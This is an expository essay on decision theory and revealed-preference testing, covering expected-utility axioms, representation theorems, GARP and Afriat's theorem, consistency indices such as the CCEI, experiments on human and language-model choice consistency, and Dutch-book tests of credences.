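# Using consistency axioms to infer an agent's own beliefs and preferences

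## The axioms of rational choice and what follows from them

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with what it believes and wants. It starts from a few axioms, which are general conditions on preference. One of them requires anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa to prefer tea to cocoa as well. An agent is consistent, or "coherent", relative to a set of axioms when it satisfies them. Theorems from the 1940s and 1950s show that an agent that satisfies the right axioms chooses as if it gave each event a probability and each outcome a value, then took the option with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. It is a further question whether the agent really holds such probabilities and values, and whether an observer, or the agent itself, can learn what the agent believes and wants from its consistent choices.

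A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the agent ever acts on it. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent ranks options by the utility of their outcomes. When an option's outcome is uncertain, the agent ranks it by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability.

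According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices. Economists have often used revealed preference instead, where an observer attributes a preference to an agent because the agent chose one option when another was available. The two notions differ when the agent is wrong about its options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, describes someone who prefers x to y but chooses y because they are mistaken about what is on offer.

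### The axioms

An agent satisfies completeness if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank a job in Oslo against a job in Lisbon, but does not think them equally good, violates it. Many philosophers do not consider this irrational, because they think rationality constrains the judgements a person holds without requiring a judgement about every pair of options. They usually require only that the person could fill the gaps without violating another axiom. Under revealed preference, nobody can violate completeness, because a person who has to choose will choose something. An observer who records only choices therefore cannot detect incomplete preferences.

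Transitivity requires that an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The standard argument for it is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that leaves the agent worse off for certain. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and starts with a cup of tea. She swaps the tea for cocoa and the cocoa for coffee, then pays a penny to swap the coffee for tea. She wanted every swap, but she ends up with the tea she started with and a penny less. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all the axioms of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind. One reply is that she could foresee the last trade and keep her tea, or choose a plan at the outset and stick to it. Gustafsson spends a chapter rebutting the second option, known as resolute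 choice.

Continuity and independence concern gambles with known chances. Take three outcomes that an agent ranks from worst to best. Under continuity, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. If the outcomes are death, nothing and ten dollars, there must be some risk of death, however tiny, that the agent would run for the ten dollars. Many people deny this, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

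An agent satisfies independence if mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses its ranking of the two. Someone who prefers an opera ticket to a football ticket should prefer a coin toss for the opera ticket to a coin toss for the football ticket, with nothing on tails in either case. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and they do so without seeming irrational, even though the axiom sounds innocuous.

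In most real decisions, nobody tells the agent the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage wanted an axiom that did not require them, and called it the sure-thing principle. Savage (1972) introduces it in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, so he should buy. In the formal version, which parallels independence, if two acts lead to the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's ranking of the acts does not depend on what that shared outcome is.

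The principle is safe to apply only when the act does not affect the event. A smoker might reason that whether he lives long or dies young, he would rather have smoked, so he should carry on. But smoking changes his chances of dying young. To apply the principle properly, an observer must therefore already know which events the agent thinks its acts don't affect, even though the agent's beliefs are what the observer is trying to infer.

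Credences have their own axioms: no credence is below 0, the credence in something certain is 1, and the credence that one or the other of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of the credences in each. To satisfy them, a person with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow must have credence 0.4 in a dry day. If he instead had credence 0.6 in each, he would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by his own credences but together lose money whatever happens.

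### The representation theorems

A representation theorem is a proof that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function, credences or both fit them. Some representation theorems also include the converse. The simplest one covers a finite list of options with no uncertainty, and needs only completeness and transitivity. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates it with Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better options in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Because her preferences are complete, every option has a row, and because they are transitive, no option belongs in two. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is then a utility function.

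These numbers give only the order of Jill's preferences, so they can't be used to compare gambles. An even chance between the options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance between the options numbered 0 and 5. Changing the top option's number from 5 to 10 leaves Jill's ranking the same, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now beats the first.

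John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got a richer scale in 1944 by making gambles themselves the objects of preference. They proved that an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. For a gamble L that yields outcome O₁ with chance p₁, O₂ with chance p₂ and so on, that is

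EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The utility function is unique up to positive linear transformation. If u represents an agent's preferences, the only other functions that do are those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are fixed. This means that utilities don't measure how strongly someone desires an outcome in absolute terms. Two people may have identical preferences over every gamble even if one adores the best outcome and the other finds it merely bearable.

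Savage went further and dropped the assumption that the chances are known. His agent ranks acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, emphasizes how striking it is that axioms that presuppose no numbers yield both probabilities and utilities.

Savage derives probabilities from choices between bets. In his example, a man holds two eggs, one brown and one white, and Savage offers him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. One of Savage's axioms is that the size of the prize doesn't affect which egg he names. Comparisons like this order events by probability, and a further axiom lets Savage divide the world into events as improbable as he likes, which can be modeled as sequences of coin tosses. Ten tosses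 of a coin that the agent believes is fair have 1,024 possible sequences. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on 615 sequences than on rain, its credence in rain lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses can make this interval as narrow as one likes. Once events have probabilities, acts can be treated as gambles, and reasoning like von Neumann and Morgenstern's gives the utilities. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has exactly one credence function and a utility function that is unique up to positive linear transformation.

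Uniqueness requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including some that make no sense, such as an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's rival theory that needs no such acts. But in Jeffrey's theory, two different credence functions can fit the same preferences, and they may even differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

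### Reading the numbers off choices

A small example shows how an observer gets from preferences to numbers. Let an agent prefer a piano (A) to a guitar (B), and a guitar to a tambourine (C). Zero and unit are free, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer the guitar for certain against a gamble that yields the piano with chance p and the tambourine otherwise. When p is close to 1 the agent takes the gamble, and when p is close to 0 it takes the guitar. Given the axioms there is exactly one value of p at which it is indifferent. Suppose that value is 0.7. Then

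u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

To measure an agent's credence in rain tomorrow, we can offer it a choice between two gambles. One gives it the piano if it rains, the other gives it the piano with a known chance, and both give it the tambourine otherwise. The prizes are the same, so only the probabilities can affect the choice, and if the agent is indifferent when the known chance is 0.6, its credence in rain is 0.6. This inference assumes that the agent values the piano equally whether or not it rains. If the prize were an umbrella, the agent might be indifferent at 0.6 even with a lower credence in rain, because umbrellas are worth more in the rain.

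Neither answer could have been inconsistent by itself, since each only sets an unknown value. Together they determine how the agent must rank all other bets on these instruments and tomorrow's weather. A bet that pays the guitar if it rains and the tambourine if it is dry has expected utility 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A bet that pays the piano if it is dry and the tambourine if it rains has expected utility 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. So the agent must prefer the first bet, which is not obvious without the calculation.

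Suppose that the agent, when asked directly, prefers to bet on the piano. No credences and utilities fit all three answers, so the agent has found a conflict in its own preferences, but the calculation does not show which answer is wrong. The agent may value the guitar less than it first indicated (any utility below about 0.67 would remove the conflict), its credence in rain may be lower (below about 0.59), or the last answer may have been a slip. Because the two expected utilities are so close, at 0.42 and 0.40, the conflict could also come from imprecision in the first two answers.

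Collecting such answers is difficult because one choice can change what the next offer means. Savage imagines a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer. Once the man has chosen the swim, he is entitled to it, so a shower or beer offered next would be in addition to the swim. W. Allen Wallis, a fellow statistician, suggested having the man rank all three, knowing that the experimenter will draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. Savage thought that someone checking his own consistency need only ask himself what he would do in a given situation. He objected to basing preference on reports of how a person feels.

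### From choices to beliefs and desires

It is tempting to run the method in reverse and treat consistency as a window on the mind. The inference has three steps.

1. The agent's choices satisfy the axioms.
2. So some credences and some utility function fit those choices.
3. Those credences and utilities are the agent's own, and amount to what it believes and wants.

The theorems concern preferences over an enormous set of gambles or acts, but an observer can check the axioms only against the few choices on record. For purchases made within a budget, economists have a test suited to finite records, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The theorems prove that numbers fitting the preferences exist when the axioms hold, but many different numbers will usually fit a short record of choices.

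None of the theorems implies that the numbers it derives are the agent's own credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller who never tires but is still a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy the axioms, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger but still chooses what keeps her safe. Because the theorem takes only preferences as input, it returns the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

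One may well doubt that a man like Holmes is possible, since a desire that never shows in anyone's preferences is a strange sort of desire. People who regard utility as just a summary of preferences will see no gap between the two. Meacham and Weisberg reply that anyone who rules Holmes out has added an assumption about how minds and preferences are connected, and that this assumption needs its own defence. That seems right, though it leaves open whether some such assumption is true.

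How much this matters depends on what the axioms are for. Buchak's *Decision Theory* distinguishes descriptive, normative and interpretive uses. Psychologists and economists who want to describe behaviour need a model that predicts well, and most have modified the theory because people violate the axioms in fairly regular ways. They may treat whether its numbers match anything in the mind as a secondary concern. The normative use is to criticise decisions. Savage's main purpose was "to police my own decisions for consistency", which only requires finding a conflict, as in the example of the guitar and the piano. The critic doesn't have to claim to know what the agent really wants.

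The interpretive use does need the whole inference. This use goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 sought a way to measure degrees of belief through the choices a person would make. Interpreters in this tradition assume that the agent is roughly consistent and work back to its beliefs and desires. Real people lapse, so Buchak proposes that the interpreter find the nearest set of preferences that satisfies the axioms and infer the beliefs and desires from that set. A woman who gets up at seven most days to run, but sometimes sleeps through her alarm, still counts as preferring to run. As Buchak acknowledges, the method has trouble with anyone whose beliefs or desires really do conflict, because it treats every conflict as a failure to act on beliefs and desires that are themselves consistent. One remedy Buchak suggests is to treat an agent as being of two minds when its preferences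 cluster around two different consistent sets.

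## Testing whether choices fit one set of preferences

GARP is the economists' test for whether a finite list of purchases is consistent. For each purchase, the observer needs to know the prices and the bundle, which is the quantity of each good the agent bought. Each purchase reveals a preference for that bundle over the others the agent could have afforded. The purchases are consistent if a single ranking of bundles could account for all of these preferences.

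### From Samuelson's axiom to Afriat's theorem

*New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson in 1938 to Hal Varian in 1982. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys x when y is affordable must never buy y when x is affordable. Samuelson showed that shoppers with ordinary preferences satisfy the axiom, but left open whether everyone who satisfies it has such preferences.

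The weak axiom is enough to test whether choices fit one set of preferences when there are two goods, but not when there are three. Suppose Ana buys an apple for 2 dollars on Monday, when a banana costs 1 dollar and a pear costs 3. On Tuesday she buys a banana for 2 dollars when a pear costs 1 and an apple costs 3, and on Wednesday she buys a pear for 2 dollars when an apple costs 1 and a banana costs 3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they imply that she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples.

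Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out cycles of any length, but it also rules out indifference. Someone who doesn't care about colour violates it by buying a red apple one day and a green one the next at the same price. Samuelson and Houthakker reasoned about what a shopper would buy at every possible set of prices, which nobody observes. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a condition that applies to a finite list of purchases. Varian restated it as GARP and suggested a fast way to check it.

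The statement of GARP uses pᵢ for the prices on occasion i and xᵢ for the bundle the agent bought then. At those prices, bundle xⱼ costs pᵢ·xⱼ.

- Bundle xᵢ is *directly revealed preferred* to xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, which means that the agent could have afforded xⱼ when it bought xᵢ. The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less than xᵢ.
- Bundle xᵢ is *revealed preferred* to xⱼ if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. This wider relation is the transitive closure of the direct one.
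- The purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, xⱼ is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

The red and green apples satisfy GARP, because neither was cheaper than the other. Ana's purchases violate it.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state and prove Afriat's theorem, by which three conditions are equivalent:

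1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of every good rationalises the purchases. That is, on each occasion no affordable bundle had higher utility than the one the agent bought.
3. There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every purchase, such that for all i and j

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

The inequalities in the third condition are the Afriat inequalities. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains Varian's result that uᵢ can be read as the utility of bundle xᵢ and λᵢ as the utility of one more dollar on that occasion. A concave function flattens as quantities grow, so a straight line that touches it at one bundle never falls below it. Each inequality requires the utility of xⱼ to lie on or below the line that touches the function at xᵢ.

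An observer can therefore test a finite record exactly, without searching through infinitely many utility functions. For 25 purchases there are 600 inequalities in 50 unknowns, and a computer can quickly determine whether any numbers satisfy them all. If some do, they also define a utility function, in which the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ). If none do, no utility function that increases with every good fits the purchases, whatever its shape.

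The theorem needs the assumption that the agent wants more of something. Without it, every record would pass, because an agent indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. Assuming that utility is concave doesn't make the test stricter. If any utility function that rewards having more fits the purchases, a concave one does too, so no list of purchases from ordinary budgets could show that an agent's utility is not concave.

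### A record that fails and a record that passes

Ben buys apples and pears. One week apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1, and he buys 4 apples and 1 pear, or (4, 1) for short. The next week apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, and he buys (1, 4). Each bundle cost him 9 dollars when he bought it, and on each occasion the other bundle would have cost 6. So each is directly and strictly revealed preferred to the other, and GARP fails. The Afriat inequalities fail as well. They require

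u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂,

and adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

Carla faces the same prices and also spends 9 dollars each week, but she buys (1, 7) when pears are cheap and (7, 1) when apples are cheap. On each occasion the other bundle would have cost 15 dollars, so she could not have bought it. Her purchases reveal no preference between the two bundles, and they satisfy GARP.

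Many utility functions fit what Carla bought. With x for apples and y for pears, three of them are

- (x + 5)(y + 5),
- the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y,
- the smaller of 2x + y and x + 2y + 5.

Under the first two, Carla likes her two bundles equally. Under the last, she likes (7, 1) better, and moving the 5 to the other expression would make her like (1, 7) better. The functions also predict different future purchases. If both fruits cost 1 dollar and she had 8 dollars to spend, she would buy 4 of each under the first two functions, and 6.5 apples and 1.5 pears under the last. Her purchases do rule out some functions, such as x times y, under which she would have spent half her money on each fruit. But many functions still fit her purchases, which makes it harder to infer her goals from them.

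### Scoring the violations

A record either passes GARP or fails it, and long records of real choices nearly always contain a violation, so researchers usually report how close a record comes to passing. The most common score is the CCEI, which Afriat proposed in 1973. To compute it, the observer multiplies every budget by the same factor e, between 0 and 1, so that bundle xⱼ counts as affordable on occasion i only if it would have cost at most e times what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation is left. Ben spent 9 dollars each week and could have bought the other week's bundle for 6. The conflict disappears once his budgets shrink to 6 dollars, so his CCEI is 6/9, or 2/3.

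Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an alternative. Imagine a trader who knows Ben's habits and has (4, 1) in stock. In the first week she sells it to him for 9 dollars and buys (1, 4) on the market for 6. In the second week she sells him (1, 4) for 9 dollars and buys (4, 1) for 6. She ends with the stock she started with and 6 dollars of profit. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what Ben spent:

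(3 + 3) / (9 + 9) = 1/3.

For Ben, the index equals one minus the CCEI, but only because his two purchases mirror each other. The two measures can differ widely because the CCEI depends on the easiest link to break in each cycle, however large the other links are. Suppose Dan buys (4, 1) for 9 dollars in the first week, when (1, 7) would have cost the same. In the second week he spends his whole budget of 15 dollars on (1, 7), although (4, 1) would have cost only 6. He violates GARP, and his money pump index is 9/24, or 0.375. Yet his CCEI is 1, a perfect score, because shrinking his first budget even slightly makes (1, 7) unaffordable and breaks the cycle. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that such exact ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random and the agent spends its whole budget. But random prices don't rule out near-ties. If (1, 7) had been a cent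 cheaper in the first week, Dan's CCEI would have been just below 1 and his money pump index still about 0.375.

Many researchers describe a shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies the shopper could have achieved the same thing for less money, and it is unclear what that thing would be. It can't be utility in the usual sense, because no utility function fits the shopper's choices. It can't be the bundles either, because in one of Echenique's examples with a CCEI of 0.8, the shopper could have bought the same two bundles for 35 percent less, rather than 20 percent, by swapping the occasions on which they bought them.

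Matthew Polisson and John Quah offer a more careful reading. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the shopper could never have bought a better bundle than the chosen one while spending 20 percent less. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), they say they see no difficulty in interpreting the index. Echenique also recommends their wording, but points out that it is weaker than saying the shopper wasted money, since the shortfall may lie in a single purchase.

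Echenique also objects to using the CCEI to rank people. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have two personalities, Jekyll and Hyde, who want very different things. Alice shops as Hyde in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice seems much more consistent, but at the prices in the example both have a CCEI of 0.8. In another of his examples, making a shopper's two personalities less alike raises the score. The CCEI also has no natural pass mark. Varian suggested 0.95, for what he called "sentimental reasons".

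Polisson and Quah's reading answers the complaint about waste, but it doesn't help distinguish Alice from Bob. The Houtman–Maks index does, by counting the choices in the largest set that satisfies GARP. It is 9 out of 10 for Alice, because dropping her one purchase as Jekyll leaves no conflict, and 5 out of 10 for Bob. Unlike the CCEI, which reflects how severe the worst conflict is, the index shows how many choices one would have to discard. Echenique advises reporting several measures together.

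Money pumps can also be measured against a stricter standard than GARP. Suppose someone buys 10 loaves when bread costs 2 dollars and only 5 when it costs 1, because they had less money that week. This satisfies GARP, but a trader could supply the same 15 loaves by buying 5 at the high price and 10 at the low one, and keep 5 dollars. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study the largest profit a trader could make this way. They prove that it equals the consumer's smallest possible overpayment, across all utility functions, if the consumer is trying to get the most total utility from one budget that covers every period. Someone whose income varies from week to week may have no reason to treat their spending as one budget, so a profit for the trader does not always mean that the shopper's preferences conflict.

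### Could the agent have failed?

Passing a consistency test means little if almost any behaviour would have passed. Economists call a test's ability to detect inconsistent choices its power. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real shoppers with imaginary ones who pick a point at random on each budget line.

Ben's two budget lines cross at (3, 3). To violate GARP, he must buy more than 3 apples in the week when apples are expensive and more than 3 pears in the week when pears are expensive. Each condition holds on a third of that week's budget line, so a random chooser violates GARP with probability only 1/9. If the budget lines don't cross, no choices can violate GARP. For example, if income changes but prices don't, the agent could have afforded the bundle it bought when poorer after it became richer, but not the reverse, so no cycle can form.

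The test gets harder to pass as the number of budgets crossing at varied angles grows, but adding goods makes it easier. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two crossing budgets in which 40/49 of all possible pairs of choices (about 82 percent) satisfy GARP. Adding a third good raises the share to about 95 percent. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and don't become extreme. In any cycle that violates GARP, at least one bundle must have been affordable on an occasion when prices, relative to income, were on average higher than when the agent bought it. That can happen only if the agent's spending was concentrated on goods that were relatively cheap on the other occasion. With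 many goods, random spending is almost never that concentrated. Two years of a household's supermarket receipts may therefore satisfy GARP without giving much evidence that its choices fit one set of preferences.

A test that catches random choosers can miss other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique describes a shopper who switches between two personalities, spending almost everything on one good as Hyde and on another as Jekyll. On one pair of budgets, the shopper's CCEI is 0.2. On another pair, where random choosers violate GARP just as often, the shopper doesn't violate it, because the prices that would expose the switch aren't the ones that change.

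### An experiment with 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a powerful version of the test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online. In each round the computer drew a random budget line, and the person clicked on it to divide points between a blue account and a red one. The slope of the line set the price of blue points in terms of red ones. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the person 25 euro cents for each point earned in it.

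Participants had an average CCEI of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated random choosers, all of whom violated GARP. Of the participants, 269 (22.8 percent) passed the exact test with no violations, and 534 (45.2 percent) scored above Varian's threshold of 0.95. On average, the largest consistent set contained about 22 of a person's 25 choices. Most people therefore chose far more consistently than chance would predict. *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) reported an earlier version of the experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley. Their average was higher, at 0.954, even though they faced 50 rounds, which made the test harder to pass. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, and Andrews cites averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5.

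In the Dutch study, people under 35 averaged 0.920 and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. People with more education and higher incomes also scored somewhat better. Households where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, after allowing for income, education, age and family. This link remained after controlling for past income and attitudes to risk. Choi and colleagues take it as evidence that the test measures a general ability to make decisions, though a correlation can't rule out every other explanation.

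A person can get a perfect CCEI of 1 without choosing sensibly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account in every round does so, because these choices maximise the number of blue points. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points cost more than red ones, this person could have had the same chance of winning more money by choosing red. To expose such choices, the researchers added the mirror image of each choice to each person's record, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. A person who treats the accounts as interchangeable should be as happy with the mirror image as with the original. This lowered the average CCEI to 0.733. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes versions of the index that test directly for this kind of mistake and for expected utility. GARP itself tests for neither, and someone who violates independence can still satisfy GARP.

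### Telling slips from conflicting preferences

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why a person might violate GARP. The person may slip with the mouse, miscalculate, or use a rule of thumb that doesn't fit every budget. Their preferences may also depend on something missing from the record, such as the time of day. Ben, for example, may have had a guest in the second week who loved pears. His two purchases would look the same in every case, so an observer needs either a model of error or more data to separate these explanations.

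A simple model of error assumes that an agent has one utility function U but sometimes misses the best option, with large losses of utility rarer than small ones. In Choi and colleagues' version, the probability of choosing a bundle x is proportional to e^(γU(x)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and γ measures precision. When γ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when γ is very large, it almost always chooses a bundle close to the best one. Simulating many such agents at each level of precision shows what CCEI scores to expect from people who have one set of preferences but make mistakes.

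Echenique and colleagues applied a different model to the supermarket purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. They found that 396 households violated GARP at least once, but the money pump index was typically only about 6 percent, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. They then tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of this size, and could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. This result gives limited support for consistency, because they deliberately designed the test to err on the side of not rejecting, which they acknowledge reduces its power.

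The other approach is to offer the same choice many times. If Ben picks tea over coffee in 19 trials out of 20, the exception was probably a slip. If he picks each about half the time, he may be indifferent, or his preference may keep changing. Such studies have found signs of both error and stable preference. According to Choi, Fisman and colleagues, the economists John Hey and Chris Orme found that violations of expected utility became less common with repetition, as we would expect if people were learning to avoid mistakes.

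When an agent makes the same choices repeatedly, an observer can test models of choice that allow for chance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three such models. Under the weak utility model, the agent has one fixed ranking and follows it at least half the time for every pair of options. The high certainty model raises this threshold to at least nine times out of ten. Under the random utility model, the agent has several transitive rankings and draws one for each choice.

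These models can disagree about the same agent. Suppose Eve has three equally frequent moods. In one she ranks A above B above C, in another B above C above A, and in the third C above A above B. She will then pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle, so she fails the weak utility model, even though she is consistent within each mood and satisfies the random utility model.

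Frank picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 60 percent of the time. His choices fit the weak utility model with the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. A single ranking can include at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. So in any mixture of rankings, the percentages for these three choices add up to at most 200. Frank picks C over A 40 percent of the time, so his percentages add up to 90 + 90 + 40 = 220.

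*It's complicated* (2026), a study of whether people's preferences change when they form a couple, applies the same idea to budgets. It tests whether a mixture of consistent types could have produced the choices observed across a population. Such a test can reject the mixture without identifying any one person as inconsistent.

Pooling choices from different contexts can hide conflicts within each one. If an agent always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at home, and always has the reverse preferences at work, it is inconsistent in both places. Averaging the two sets of choices gives an even split for every pair, which satisfies both the weak utility model and the random utility model. Wasson and colleagues found this kind of false consistency in language models' averaged choices and recommend testing each set of choices separately before combining them.

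*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) cites research suggesting that people sometimes vary their answers because they like to randomise, rather than through error or a change of mind. Someone who can't decide between two lotteries may prefer a coin toss between them to either one, and can get it by answering differently each time. This preference is stable, but it conflicts with expected utility, under which a mixture of two lotteries can never be better than both.

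## Testing whether judgements and bets fit one set of beliefs

GARP concerns an agent's preferences, and an observer can apply it without knowing the agent's beliefs. Beliefs have an equally exact test. If an agent states its credences in a list of events, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti gives the condition under which some probability function fits them all. Inferring credences from choices alone is harder, because the observer has to infer utilities at the same time.

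### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti treated a credence as a price. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains, and will also sell that bet for 60 cents. An opponent then chooses which bets to trade with the agent, and how many of each. If some combination leaves the agent with less money whatever happens, that combination is a Dutch book.

As Andrews states the theorem, no Dutch book exists against a set of stated credences if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them. The function must also cover every event formed by combining the listed events with "and", "or" and "not".

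The man with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in a dry day pays $1.20 for two bets, one on each outcome. Each bet pays $1 if it wins, and exactly one will win, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the opponent would buy both bets from him for 80 cents and collect $1.

Doubling the bets would double the loss, so a measure of inconsistency has to fix the total amount of betting. Let bᵢ be the number of one-dollar bets on event Eᵢ that the opponent buys from the agent, with a negative number for bets the opponent sells. Let Eᵢ(w) be 1 if the event happens in state w and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent's profit in state w is then

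b₁(E₁(w) − p(E₁)) + b₂(E₂(w) − p(E₂)) + …

The opponent picks b₁, b₂, … to maximise the lowest profit in any state, subject to |b₁| + |b₂| + … ≤ 1. The maximum, L, can be found by linear programming. It is the agent's guaranteed loss per unit of stake, and it is zero exactly when the credences are consistent.

The opponent's profit against the man is 0.4b₁ − 0.6b₂ if it rains and 0.4b₂ − 0.6b₁ if it is dry. The average of the two is −0.1(b₁ + b₂), which can't exceed 0.1 when the stakes add up to at most 1. The opponent makes exactly 0.1 in both states by selling him half a bet of each kind, so L = 0.1.

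L is also the smallest d for which the agent could make its credences consistent without changing any of them by more than d. This follows from the duality theorem for linear programs. The man could lower both credences from 0.6 to 0.5. But he could also make them consistent by keeping 0.6 for rain and lowering the other to 0.4, so the test doesn't show which credence is wrong.

Checking credences two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose the man has credence 0.7 in rain, 0.6 in wind, and 0.2 in both together. Any two of these fit some probability function, but all three do not, because the credence in both must be at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. The opponent sells him a bet on rain and a bet on wind for 1.30 dollars in total, and buys a bet on both from him for 20 cents. If there is rain, wind or both, he receives a net 1 dollar from the bets, and otherwise nothing. He has paid a net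 1.10 dollars, so he loses at least 10 cents.

Long lists of events are harder to check. Twenty logically unrelated events divide the world into more than a million states, and the linear program has a constraint for each. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches why there may be no fast general method. Suppose an agent sells n bets for 1 dollar each, and each bet pays n + 1 dollars if its own statement, of the form "p and not q and r", is true. Buying all of them guarantees a profit exactly when at least one of the statements must be true. Working that out is NP-hard, so no known method always does it in polynomial time. An agent could therefore be open to a Dutch book that nobody could find in practice.

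Dutch books can also expose bad plans for revising beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis used one to argue for conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns E should change its credence in H to its old credence that H and E are both true, divided by its old credence in E. Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that tomorrow will start cloudy and 0.4 that it will start cloudy and then rain. If she sees clouds, her credence in rain should become 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but she plans to make it 0.6.

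Tonight she pays 80 cents for a bet that pays 1 dollar if the morning is cloudy and it then rains, and that refunds her 80 cents if the morning is clear. She also pays 10 cents for a bet that pays 20 cents if the morning is cloudy. Both prices are fair given her credences. If the morning is clear, she gets the 80-cent refund. If it is cloudy, she collects 20 cents and sells the rain bet for 60 cents. Either way, she gets back 80 of the 90 cents she spent.

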